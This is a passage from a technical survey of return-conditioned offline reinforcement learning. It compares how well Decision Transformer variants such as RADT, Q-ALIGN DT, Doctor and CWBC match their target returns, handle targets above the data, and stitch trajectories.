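| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" (RADT) reports that its model reduces the error, meaning the gap between target and actual return, by 65.5% overall compared with the Decision Transformer. Most of that reduction comes from Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error has a standard error of 137. On the other three games, RADT roughly halves the error. Its error of 40.7 on Qbert is still larger than that of a model that always earns the middle of the range. In Pong, StARformer, another transformer variant, came close to RADT with an error of 10.9, perhaps because it has a stronger image encoder.

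### Whether old returns-to-go matter

The Decision Transformer receives a return-to-go for every step in its window. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that all but the latest are redundant. Their argument rests on the subtraction rule, which implies that

$$\hat{R}_{t-1} - \hat{R}_t = r_{t-1}$$

A list of returns-to-go therefore contains the same information as the latest return-to-go plus the past rewards. In the standard model of a partly hidden environment, an agent works out the probable state from its observations and actions, and past rewards add nothing, so only the latest return-to-go adds information about the future.

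The Decoupled Decision Transformer feeds only observations and actions into the transformer, which shortens the input by a third. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the transformer's output just before the network predicts the action. On the nine locomotion datasets, this design raised the average score from 75.0 to 82.6. Almost half of the gain came from Hopper's medium data.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the original design and only blocked the redundant old returns-to-go, the average rose to just 75.3. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the rest of the redesign, in which the target no longer competes with other tokens for attention. This fits the results for RADT, where scaling and shifting by the return also produced much of the improvement. But Wang, Liu and colleagues report only the highest returns their model achieved, not its returns across a range of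 targets, so it is unclear whether the model follows its target more closely.

Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions to the argument. Past rewards can contain information about the hidden state that the observations lack, and they can help a network learn to distinguish states that look alike but yield very different rewards. On the stochastic game 2048, all three designs averaged 0.93, far above the 0.57 that Paster and colleagues measured for the Decision Transformer on the same kind of data. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

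### Training higher targets to produce better actions

Q-ALIGN DT, which Yang and Zhang presented in 2026, changes the training loss. It adds a critic to estimate Q-values and penalises the policy if a higher target leads to an action of lower value. Yang and Zhang first train the critic on the data and then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a short stretch of a trajectory from the dataset.
2. Update the critic. Its estimate for the recorded action should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. To choose that next action, the policy receives returns-to-go raised by a fixed amount, so the critic learns what happens when the user asks for more.
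3. Let the policy predict an action â from the recorded returns-to-go, add a random number δ to all of them, and let it predict again, giving â^δ.
4. Compare the critic's values for the two actions. If the value moved in the opposite direction to δ, add |Q(s, â^δ) − Q(s, â)| to the usual imitation loss, multiplied by a chosen weight. Otherwise add nothing.

For example, if a higher request lowers the value from 320 to 310, the penalty is 10 before weighting. If the value rises to 330 or 400, there is no penalty. The rule therefore only enforces the correct order of actions. A policy that always earned half of the requested return would satisfy it, so only the imitation loss can make the return match the requested amount.

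Yang and Zhang tried rewarding larger differences in value even when the order was already right. With this change, the highest score on Walker's medium data fell from 95.1 to 14.3, probably because the policy moved towards actions whose values the critic couldn't estimate reliably.

The critic also has to keep learning alongside the policy. When it was frozen after its initial training, the average alignment error rose from 9.1 to 23.1. Most of the increase occurred at low targets, where the robot often fell within the first few steps and earned almost nothing. Even a low target requires the robot to stay upright and move slowly.

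Yang and Zhang explain the improvement by counting policies. With ten possible targets and ten possible actions in a state, there are 10 billion ways to assign an action to each target, but only 92,378 of them never give a higher target a lower-value action. Having fewer policies tightens the error bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, but the relevant term depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of their number, so it falls by only 16% in this example. The measured error fell by 58%, so the counting argument can't account for most of the improvement.

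### What the Q-ALIGN results measure

Yang and Zhang ran each model at targets 100 raw points apart, with 30 episodes per target and five training runs. For each target they compared the average achieved score with the requested score, and then took the root mean square of the gaps. These are the averages over nine locomotion datasets:

| Model | Alignment error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
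| RADT | 18.6 |
| QT, trained to prefer high-value actions | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 |

RADT was still closer to its targets on two of the three Hopper datasets. Adding only the alignment loss to the Decision Transformer lowered its error from 21.4 to 12.8. The remaining improvement came from a small convolution layer, which mixes information from neighbouring tokens before attention. Adding only that layer lowered the error from 21.4 to 19.3.

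The targets covered the same range for every dataset of a given robot. For HalfCheetah they ran from −280 to 12,135 raw points, which D4RL converts to scores of 0 and 100. A model that simply imitates the medium data for HalfCheetah scores only about 43, so more than half of the targets were above that. A model that always scored 43 would have an error of 29.7, and one that matched every target up to 43 and scored 43 on the rest would still have an error of 24.8.

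The Decision Transformer's error on that dataset was 29.2, which does suggest a flat line. Q-ALIGN DT's error was 12.4, and its highest score was 65. A model that matched every target up to 65 and scored 65 on all higher targets would have an error of 11.8, so Q-ALIGN DT seems to follow targets closely up to its highest score. But raising such a model's maximum score from 43 to 65 would by itself remove 13 points of error, so much of Q-ALIGN DT's 17-point improvement over the Decision Transformer reflects higher returns rather than a closer match to targets within the range of the data.

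On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the error barely differs between a model that follows its target and one that ignores it. The Decision Transformer's highest score there is about 37. A model that always scored at that level would have an error of 31.8, and one that matched every target up to that level and stayed there for higher targets would have an error of 29.1. The Decision Transformer's error was 30.9. RADT's error on the same dataset was 50.2, although Tanaka and colleagues measured only 1.8 for targets within the data's range. RADT probably fails at targets far above that range, which Tanaka and colleagues did not test.

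The medium-expert datasets are a better test because they include trajectories at about expert level. Q-ALIGN DT lowered the error from 19.8 to 1.2 on HalfCheetah, from 18.9 to 6.8 on Walker and from 16.9 to 11.7 on Hopper. The HalfCheetah result is especially good because these data contain few examples between the medium and expert levels.

Yang and Zhang also used this HalfCheetah model for a task it had not trained on, running at a requested speed. They tried 40 candidates to find return targets for the lowest and highest speeds, then interpolated linearly for the speeds in between. The penalty for running at the wrong speed averaged 142 per episode, compared with 765 for the Decision Transformer. Interpolation works only if behaviour changes smoothly with the target, so this is good evidence of sensitivity. It is weaker evidence of alignment, because Yang and Zhang tuned the targets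 by trial and error.

The method depends on a critic that ranks actions well. The critic's values had a correlation of 0.94 with the returns the policy achieved on Hopper's medium data, but only 0.26 on one AntMaze dataset, where rewards are sparse. Yang and Zhang see this as a limitation of their method.

### Checking each action before taking it

A critic can also help at run time. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model called Doctor. Its transformer learns to fill in returns, states and actions that are hidden at random in each training trajectory. It also learns to estimate the value of an action, and these estimates serve as the *verifier*.

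Suppose the user asks for a return of 50. At each step, the program draws several targets close to 50, and the model proposes one action for each. The verifier estimates the return to expect after each proposal, and the program takes the action whose estimate is closest to 50. It then subtracts the reward from the target and repeats the procedure. (If future rewards are discounted, it also divides by the discount factor.)

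Pei and colleagues define the error of a single decision as

$$\left| g - Q^*(h, a) \right|$$

where g is the current target, h the history and Q* the expected return if the agent continues as well as it can with actions that the data allow it to evaluate. If the best of the proposals misses the target by ρ, and every estimate by the verifier is within ε of the true value, then the chosen action misses by at most ρ + 2ε. The verifier can make the best proposal look worse by ε and another look better by ε. More proposals can reduce ρ but not ε.

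This error concerns an expected return, and a single episode can still miss by much more. For a target G and an episode return R, the average squared miss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - G)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[R] - G\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The first part is zero if the policy's average return equals the target. The second remains as long as returns vary between episodes, and in a random environment perhaps no policy can remove it. Yang and Zhang average the returns of 30 episodes before comparing them with the target, which removes most of this variation from their measure, whereas Tanaka and colleagues' measure includes it.

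In a deterministic environment without discounting, errors in single decisions carry over directly to the final miss. Q*(h, a) − g is the gap between the best total still possible and the requested total. Subtracting a reward from both totals leaves the gap unchanged, and after the last step the gap equals the episode's miss. With an exact verifier, the gap never grows as long as the best action is always among the proposals.

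If the user asks for 50 and the best possible return is 100, the selection rule would make the agent give up 50 points of achievable return as early as it could and then play perfectly. A game opponent would blunder at the start and then play like an expert. The sampled targets should reduce this effect, because the proposals imitate trajectories that earned about 50. But a total return alone doesn't determine when in the episode an agent should earn it. Yang and Zhang noticed a related problem in Q-ALIGN DT, which sometimes postponed earning its return until late in the episode.

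To test Doctor, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return trajectories from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker. Their plots show Doctor closer to the diagonal than the Decision Transformer over a wide range of targets, but they give no error figures for this comparison. The numbers they do give compare Doctor with reduced versions of itself on the medium data for three robots:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
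|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16.2 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Without the verifier | 26.2 | 12.9 | 28.6 |
| Without random masking | 32.3 | 14.5 | 24.1 |

The verifier clearly helped on HalfCheetah and Walker. On Hopper, the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs. Increasing the number of proposals from 2 to 300 improved alignment on Hopper's reduced medium-replay data, which is consistent with the bound. The model evaluates the proposals in parallel, so a decision took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for the Decision Transformer.

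Pei and colleagues also show three runs in a maze with targets of 10, 40 and 80, where Doctor's returns were 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The reward is positive everywhere in this maze and grows as the agent approaches the goal, so a target of 10 may be too low to achieve in a 300-step episode.

### Inside a one-layer model

Joseph's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* examines a model small enough to study component by component. The model controls an agent in a grid game with randomly moving obstacles. Reaching the goal square earns up to 1, and slower routes earn less. Hitting a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with −1, and surviving without reaching the goal earns 0. The model's training data came from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent while that agent was still learning. The model has a single layer with two *attention heads*, units that each compute their own attention weights.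 Its only inputs are the current state and return-to-go, so it can't base its choices on earlier actions.

The plot of achieved against requested returns is S-shaped. The average return matches the target at −1, at 0 and near 1, but not in between. Joseph points out that no return-to-go in the training data lies between −1 and 0. Some lie between 0 and 1, but low positive returns are rare, and to earn one the agent must reach the goal after a particular number of steps while obstacles randomly block its way. A target within the range of returns in the data can therefore have few or no examples near it.

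The model learned roughly three ways of behaving rather than a smooth scale of skill. With a target of 0.9, it avoided obstacles and entered the goal. With a target of 0, it avoided both, and with a target of −1, it avoided only the goal. Joseph then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Doing this to one head made the model enter the goal from above even with a target of −1, while doing it to another made the model walk into obstacles with a target of 0.9.

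The return token makes the model more likely to move forward, and a higher target strengthens this effect. When an object is directly ahead, the head responsible for avoiding obstacles shifts its attention from the return token to the state token, which suppresses forward movement. So even at a high target, the model behaves correctly partly by paying little attention to the return token. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, but it shows why attention weights alone are a poor measure of a target's influence. That influence also depends on what each token contributes when the network attends to it. The curves of achieved returns are better evidence that the Decision Transformer neglects its target.

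### Whether closer alignment lowers the best score

In the published comparisons, models with better alignment also achieve higher scores when the user asks for a high return. These are averages over the nine usual locomotion datasets:

| Model | Average score at a high target |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| RADT | 82.0 |
| Doctor | 85.5 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 |

The figures come from different papers, and the repaired models have extra components that could raise scores for other reasons. A critic in particular can identify good actions that a return label alone would not. At the end of training, Q-ALIGN DT averaged 92.1 and the Decision Transformer 73.8, so Q-ALIGN DT's lead doesn't depend on stopping at the best moment. RADT took about 28% longer to train than the Decision Transformer in one test, and Q-ALIGN DT about 38% longer in another.

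Performing well and matching the target are compatible in principle at the highest achievable target, because a model has to perform well to match it. At lower targets, the two conflict if training rewards high-value actions regardless of the target. QT averaged 89.8 at high targets, well above the Decision Transformer, but its alignment error was larger than that of a model that always scores 50. On Walker's medium-expert data, its error was 63.7, about what a model would get by scoring 107 at every target from 0 to 100.

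## Targets above anything in the data

Users often want better performance than the data contain, as when a developer with recordings of mediocre driving wants a model that drives well. The obvious way to ask for this is to set a target higher than any recorded return. Such a target may be *unrecorded*, meaning that some policy could achieve it but no trajectory in the dataset did, or *impossible*, meaning that no policy can achieve it. In the 20-step, four-state task described earlier, a return of 19 is almost certainly unrecorded, and a return of 25 is impossible.

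The reweighting formula gives no answer for either kind. With probabilities estimated from the data, it becomes a ratio of counts:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{N(s, a, g)}{N(s, g)}$$

N(s, g) is the number of times a recorded trajectory passed through state s and earned g from there, and N(s, a, g) is the number of those times the agent took action a in s. If no trajectory earned g from s, both counts are zero for every action, so the ratio N(s, a, g) / N(s, g) is undefined. The network's output then depends on how it generalises from other targets.

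Even a modest target can become impossible partway through an episode. Suppose a task has 100 steps, gives a reward of at most 1 per step, and the user asks for a return of 90. If the agent receives no reward in the first 20 steps, the return-to-go is still 90, but the remaining 80 steps can give at most 80.

### Three ways to continue a curve

Suppose a robot only has to choose a throttle setting between 0 and 1. Its return is 100 times the setting up to 0.7, and zero above that because it falls over. The data contain settings from 0 to 0.5, so the recorded returns run from 0 to 50. The table shows three rules that a network might follow for targets above 50.

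| Rule above a target of 50 | Return when asked for 65 | Return when asked for 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle keeps rising with the target | 65 | 0 |
| Throttle stays at 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Throttle falls back towards 0 | 35 | 10 |

All three rules fit the data perfectly, so they have the same training loss. The first rule exactly achieves a target of 65, which isn't in the data, but fails completely at the impossible target of 90. Nothing in the data shows that the limit is 70.

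Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar possibilities for a model's score when the target exceeds the best recorded return. The score can keep rising with the target, level off near the best recorded return, or collapse. They consider the first outcome hard or even impossible to achieve with poor data, and aim for the second.

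### The Seaquest claim

Chen and colleagues write that they can give the Decision Transformer a target above the best return in the dataset on some Atari games, naming only Seaquest, and conclude that it is sometimes capable of extrapolation. In their main experiments, they set the target at about five times the dataset's best return for both Seaquest and Qbert.

| | Seaquest | Qbert |
|---|---|---|
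| Best return in the data, implied by the target | About 290 | About 500 |
| Target | 1,450 | 2,500 |
| Decision Transformer's average score | 1,129 | 2,216 |
| Same transformer without a target | 969 | 2,464 |
| Professional player | 42,055 | 13,455 |

The transformer without a target input earns more than three times the best recorded return in Seaquest and nearly five times in Qbert, and those scores can't be a response to a high target. The Decision Transformer appears to earn about four times the best return in both games. Its advantage over the transformer without a target in Seaquest is less than one standard deviation of its own results, and in Qbert it does slightly worse.

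The figures may also be on different scales. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the same source and notes that its rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, so a hit worth many points in the game counts as 1 in the data. If Chen and colleagues calculated the best return from clipped rewards but reported scores in game points, a score above the "best return" would not mean that the model had beaten the best recorded game. The fivefold target would also partly reflect the difference in scale.

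Joseph told a reader who asked about Seaquest that an earlier model in the grid-world project had also seemed to extrapolate, but that this might be a coincidence. Some of the functions from target to behaviour that a network can learn, like the first throttle rule, will happen to extrapolate usefully in certain games. Joseph would find it more interesting if a model developed qualitatively different behaviour at targets outside the training range.

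Another result in the same paper suggests that very high targets can hurt performance. Chen and colleagues used expert-level targets for Hopper and Walker, but found that a target of 6,000, about half the expert level, worked better for HalfCheetah. They attribute this to the lower returns in the HalfCheetah data.

### Why some models collapse

Nguyen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the plain feedforward network, on the three Walker datasets. When the target rose above the best recorded return, RvS's score held steady with the medium and medium-expert data but dropped quickly with the medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns. The Decision Transformer's score stayed level on all three datasets.

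Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer is robust because its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return token and still predict actions well from the states. To test this, they joined each return-to-go and the state at the same step into a single token. Over ten training runs, the modified model's score followed the target much more closely, but fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data.

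The experiment supports their explanation, although training could still set the weights on the return to zero when the inputs are joined. The result also gives a less favorable reason for the Decision Transformer's stability. If a model's actions depend little on targets within the data's range, they probably depend little on excessive targets too. This protects its score but makes it less useful to anyone who wants to choose a return.

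Excessive targets cause an additional difficulty for RvS because its input is the return-to-go divided by the number of remaining steps. Suppose the best trajectory earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, and the user asks for 4,000 instead of 3,000. If the agent keeps pace with the best trajectory, the requested average starts at 4 per step, rises to 5 with 500 steps left and reaches 13 with 100 steps left. The Decision Transformer's return-to-go would stay 1,000 above that of the best trajectory. The division can't be the only cause of collapse, because the modified Decision Transformer also collapsed without it.

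### Training a response to excessive targets

To prevent a collapse, Nguyen and colleagues propose ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), which changes how training uses the data in two ways.

The first change makes high-return trajectories more common in training. The program sorts trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\hat r^{*} - \bar r_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

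where f_b is the bin's share of the trajectories, r̄_b is its average return and r̂* is the highest return in the dataset. κ is the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile, so the exponential factor is 1 at the highest return and 0.37 at the 90th percentile. The first factor stops a nearly empty bin from dominating. With λ at 0.01, it is 0.95 for a bin with 20% of the trajectories and 0.09 for a bin with 0.1%. Unlike a filter, this weighting keeps the low-return trajectories in training.

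The second change, called conservative regularisation, teaches the network what to do when the target is too high. For trajectories in the top 5% by return, the program adds a random amount to every return-to-go, large enough that the initial target is at least the dataset's best return. It then penalises the network if the predicted action differs from the recorded one:

$$\big(a_t - \pi_\theta(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon})\big)^2$$

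Here ω_t^ε is the raised return-to-go divided by the remaining steps. In the locomotion experiments, the raised initial targets extend to about 3,460 points above the best return. The formula is undefined when the user asks for more than the data contain, so Nguyen and colleagues in effect choose to have the model do what the best trajectories did. In the throttle example, this would favour the rule that stays at 0.5.

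The tests gave the method an expert-level target on every dataset, and in several datasets that target is far above most of the recorded returns. The regularisation applies to RvS, since the Decision Transformer's performance already levels off at high targets.

| Data | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
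| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

When given the expert target, RvS trained on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data performed at the level of a random policy. The same network does much better with a suitable target. Emmons and colleagues had reported higher scores because they tuned the target for each task. Two HalfCheetah datasets account for about 63% of CWBC's total gain over RvS.

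The regularisation prevents the collapse on HalfCheetah's medium data. Regularisation alone raised the score there from 16.2 to 40.7, whereas weighting alone lowered it to 4.0. On Walker's medium-replay data, each change alone raised the score by 7 or 8 points, and the two together raised it by 19. Restricting the penalty to the best trajectories also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to all trajectories, the model did poorly on Walker's medium-replay data because it also learned to respond to excessive targets with the actions of bad trajectories.

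A simpler fix is to cap the target at the highest recorded return, but the best target for RvS varied across the Walker datasets. It was 80% of the highest recorded return on the medium data and 100% on the other two. With CWBC, an expert-level target matched or beat the best of these settings on all three. In AntMaze, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so there is no reason to set a target above 1, and the regularisation made no difference. The weighting alone raised the average success rate there from 18% to 29%.

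Nguyen and colleagues also report returns above the best in the data for Qbert and Seaquest, again with targets five times that best. They take this as a sign that their penalty still allows extrapolation. The earlier objection applies here too. On the scale where a professional player scores 100, their model scored 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, compared with 17.3 and 2.1 for cloning without a target. The experiment does show that CWBC prevents a collapse, since RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2 at the same targets.

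A model that levels off produces no warning that it has missed its target. A user who asks this HalfCheetah model for 100 and gets 42 can't tell from the result whether 100 was impossible or only missing from the data.

### Sampling a high but likely return

Lee and colleagues do not have the user choose the target. They trained one 200-million-parameter transformer on 41 Atari games. The data came from two training runs of DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on each game, so it ranged from beginner to expert play. A fixed target would be hard to choose for so many games.

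Their model places the return token after the observation, so it can predict a return before it predicts an action. At every step, the program draws a target R from

$$P(R) \propto P_\theta(R \mid \ldots)\,\exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

where P_θ is the model's own prediction from the recent observations, actions and rewards. The second factor favours high returns, much like the weighting in Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, and κ is 10, so every 10 extra points multiply the weight by 2.3.

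Suppose the model assigns a probability of about 95% to a return of 20, 5% to 60 and 0.01% to 100. After the reweighting, the program draws 20 about 39% of the time, 60 about 58% and 100 about 3%. The prediction usually keeps the target realistic, but a small error in the predicted probability of a very high return can have a large effect on which target is drawn.

The same preference for high returns can lead to gambling in a random environment. Take the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100, with each action in half the data. A model that had learned the true frequencies would give a return of 100 a probability of only 0.5%, but the program would draw that return about 93% of the time and then gamble.

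The model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, while the training data averaged 101%. It also beat the same kind of transformer without a target in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues compared the model's three best episodes in each game with the highest score in the data, and found significant improvements in a number of games. They evaluated only one training run.

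These results show that choosing targets this way raises scores, but not that the model achieves its targets. The program draws a new target at every step, and the results include no comparison of targets with achieved returns. The targets are also sums of clipped rewards, while the final scores are in game points.

### Fitting the target to each game

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that this procedure can draw targets that never occur in the data. It uses the same range for every game, but many games have no recorded episode with a return near 100. In both games whose distributions they plot, the procedure could draw targets between 60 and 100, where the dataset contained no episodes.

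Their method keeps the trained network unchanged and makes two corrections to the way the program draws targets. First, it replaces the exponential preference for high returns with a ratio counted from each game's data:

$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{expert} \mid R) \propto \frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)}$$

N(R) is the number of episodes with return R, and n_expert(R) is the number of those from the last 10% of the DQN agent's training. If 24 of 30 episodes with a return of 40 come from this period, the ratio n_expert(R)/N(R) is 0.8. A return with no recorded episodes gets no support.

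The second correction deals with errors in the network's return predictions, which differed considerably from the returns in the data for Breakout and Amidar, another Atari game. The program measures the KL divergence D between the average prediction over the first 20 steps and the distribution of recorded returns. From then on, it weights the logarithm of the network's prediction by 1/(1 + D) and gives the remaining weight to the logarithm of the recorded frequency. The prediction therefore gets all the weight if D is 0 and a quarter of it if D is 3.

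The table shows scores over 39 games, with 50 episodes per game. A score of 1 is human level, and each figure is again the average of the middle half of the results.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 1.35 |
| With corrected return predictions only | 1.37 |
| With the expert ratio only | 1.61 |
| With both | 1.73 |

The network is the same in every row, so the 28% improvement comes from the choice of targets. This is good evidence that targets affect the model's behaviour and that the original procedure often chose poor ones. It is less clear how much of the lost performance came from targets above the data, because the new method also changes how often the program draws each recorded return.

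The score improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. In Frostbite it dropped from 0.50 to 0.19. In Krull it rose from 1.02 to 6.35, almost entirely because of the corrected return predictions, although these had little effect on the overall score.

Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that the ratio can't identify an expert return if a dataset contains no expert play. Their counts also use the returns of whole episodes, so a target drawn late in an episode may be more than the agent can still earn. The method improves scores by avoiding targets that don't appear in the data, so it can't show how a model would respond to one.

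### When a higher score is evidence of extrapolation

A model can beat every trajectory in its data without extrapolating from a target. Suppose a game consists of 100 separate decisions, each worth one point, and the behaviour policy gets each one right 80% of the time. The best of 1,000 trajectories will earn about 92. A network that imitates the data without being given a target, and always takes the most probable action, will earn 100 because it leaves out the policy's mistakes.

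A test of extrapolation should therefore include a model trained on the same data without a target, which chooses its actions in the same way. It should also use several targets above the best recorded return. If the achieved return is 100 for targets of 95, 120 and 150, the model has found a good policy but is not following the target. If the achieved return rises with the target, the target is affecting the behaviour, although the match may still be a coincidence of the kind Joseph describes.

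The experimenter also has to know which targets are possible. One way to ensure this is to remove the best trajectories from a dataset before training, as Pei and colleagues did for Doctor, and then use the returns of those trajectories as targets. No model can reach an impossible target, so a test that uses one can only measure how good the resulting behaviour is.

The most promising result, described earlier, is from HalfCheetah's medium data, where Q-ALIGN DT's returns appear to follow the target well above the level of plain imitation. But Q-ALIGN DT also learns from a critic, so this result doesn't show that return labels alone are enough.

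## Reaching a target by joining parts of different trajectories

A dataset may contain every step needed to get from a starting point to a target, even if no single trajectory goes all the way. Suppose one recorded trip goes from town A to town B, and another goes from B to C. No recorded trip goes from A to C, but taking the first trip and then the second would get there. *Stitching* means joining parts of different trajectories to reach an outcome that none of them reached alone from the same starting point.

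Hindsight relabelling doesn't give a goal-conditioned model a training example that pairs state A with goal C. It takes each goal from a later point in the same trip, so the trip from A gives examples of getting from A to B, and the trip from B gives examples of getting from B to C. The ratio of counts in the previous section is again zero divided by zero, and the network's output depends on how it generalises.

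Q-learning can find the route because it learns from single steps, whichever trajectory they came from. If arriving at C earns a reward of 1, the trip from B to C gives B a high value. The update for the step that arrives at B then passes this value back towards A. Researchers call this way of learning *temporal-difference (TD) learning*.

Conditioned models can join trajectories in a weaker sense. In each state, a model without memory draws on every trajectory that passed through that state and went on to the requested outcome, so it may start along one trajectory and continue along another. The resulting path can be new, as some were in Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example. But in a deterministic environment, a perfect learner following the action counts only reaches returns that some trajectory earned from the same starting state, so a new path can't earn more than the best of those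 trajectories.

### A two-step task

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct a small deterministic task where this limit matters. The agent starts in s1, moves to s2 whatever it does, and finishes after one more action. In both states, action a1 earns 0 and action a2 earns 1, so the best return is 2. The data consist of two trajectories, each with a return of 1:

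| Trajectory | State | Return that followed | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s1 | 1 | a1 | 0 |
| A | s2 | 1 | a2 | 1 |
| B | s1 | 1 | a2 | 1 |
| B | s2 | 0 | a1 | 0 |

Both actions occur in both states, so the data fully describe the task. Q-learning assigns a2 a value of 1 in s2, so the value of s2 is also 1. In s1, a1 then has a value of 0 + 1 = 1 and a2 has a value of 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy takes a2 twice and gets a return of 2.

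In s1, both actions have the label 1, so training a Decision Transformer gives each a probability of one half. No example in s1 has the label 2, so a target of 2 gives the model an unfamiliar history. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for an unfamiliar history, the network mixes the action probabilities it learned for recorded histories that end in the same state. The only recorded history that ends in s1 is s1 with a return of 1. The model therefore acts as if the target were 1 and takes the wrong action half the time. Its average return is at most 1.5, because the first step earns 0.5 on average and the second at most 1.

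A real network might do better than the assumption allows. In s2, the higher return went with a2, and a network could apply the same pattern in s1. That would be correct in this task, but only by luck. Suppose a1 were the good action in s1 and a2 were still the good action in s2. If one trajectory takes a1 twice and the other takes a2 twice, each again earns 1, and together they give the same four combinations of state, return and action as the table above. A model that learns from those combinations one at a time can't tell the two tasks apart, although a return of 2 requires a different first action in each.

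Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of tasks to prove that every return-conditioned method without memory falls at least 0.5 short of the best return in at least one task of this kind. The result holds without any assumption about how the network generalises. The theorem doesn't cover the Decision Transformer, which receives consecutive returns-to-go and could recover each reward by subtraction.

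Brandfonbrener and colleagues argued in 2022 that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with infinite data. Stitching is therefore a different problem from low return coverage. In their four-state task, a return of 19 has a tiny but positive probability, so a large enough dataset would eventually contain it. In the two-step task, if the data come from two policies that each repeat one trajectory, collecting more data only adds copies of those two trajectories.

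### Simulating the missing trajectories

Dynamic programming solves the two-step task easily, but with neural networks it needs Bellman completeness, meaning that the network can represent the result of every backward update. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can require far larger networks than conditioning does. In one family of tasks, a return-conditioned network with 16 hidden units achieved the best possible return on tasks with up to 483 states. Q-learning networks with as many as 640 hidden units never beat a policy that always takes the same action. However, three quarters of the trajectories in the data were optimal.

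To get stitching without dynamic programming, they generate the missing trajectories by simulation:

1. Train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behaviour policy from the current state alone.
2. Let the two networks play out complete simulated trajectories from recorded starting states.
3. Keep only the trajectories whose predicted return exceeds the best return in the data.
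4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the trajectories kept.

The joining happens during the simulation. The imitating network's only input is the current state, so it can follow one recorded trajectory to a state shared with another, then follow the other. In the two-step task, the network takes each action half the time in each state, so a quarter of the simulated trajectories have a return of 2. The filter keeps only those, and a policy trained on them always takes a2.

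Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a maze where half of the trajectories take a detour to the goal and the other half go from the start only as far as an intermediate point on the best route. The best return among these trajectories was 71.8. Their method averaged 91.5 over four training runs, compared with 57.2 for the Decision Transformer and 54.0 for filtered behaviour cloning. MOPO, which also learns to simulate the environment but then trains by dynamic programming, averaged 77.9, with a spread of 42 points between runs.

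They also used three tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with two phases. Some trajectories perform only the first phase, and others start with it already complete. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Simulated trajectories | CQL | Decision Transformer | Cloning without a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object, put it in a tray | 48% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Open a drawer, take hold of the object inside | 51% | 11% | 0% | 38% |
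| Close the drawer above, open the drawer, take hold of the object | 68% | 34% | 0% | 61% |

Cloning without a target succeeded in up to 61% of attempts, while the Decision Transformer never succeeded. The return labels may explain this. Only finishing the task earns a reward, so trajectories that stop after opening the drawer have a return of 0, and no trajectory labeled 1 shows the robot opening the drawer. A model without a target still imitates opening the drawer, then imitates the trajectories that start with it open. The two models also used different kinds of network, which may account for some of the difference.

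Simulation doesn't remove the problem of rare returns. In the four-state task, simulated trajectories would be easier to produce than real ones but would reach a return of 19 no more often. In a random environment, keeping only the trajectories that beat the best recorded return would also favour lucky ones. Zhou and colleagues list such environments as an open problem.

### Unseen pairs of familiar states and goals

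*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes stitching in goal-conditioned models as a problem of generalisation. Its example has five states and two policies, each of which produces half of the data. One policy always travels from state 1 through 3 to 4, and the other from 2 through 3 to 5. States 2 and 4 are both common in the data, but no trajectory contains both.

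Imitating all the data without a goal gives an average of the two policies:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

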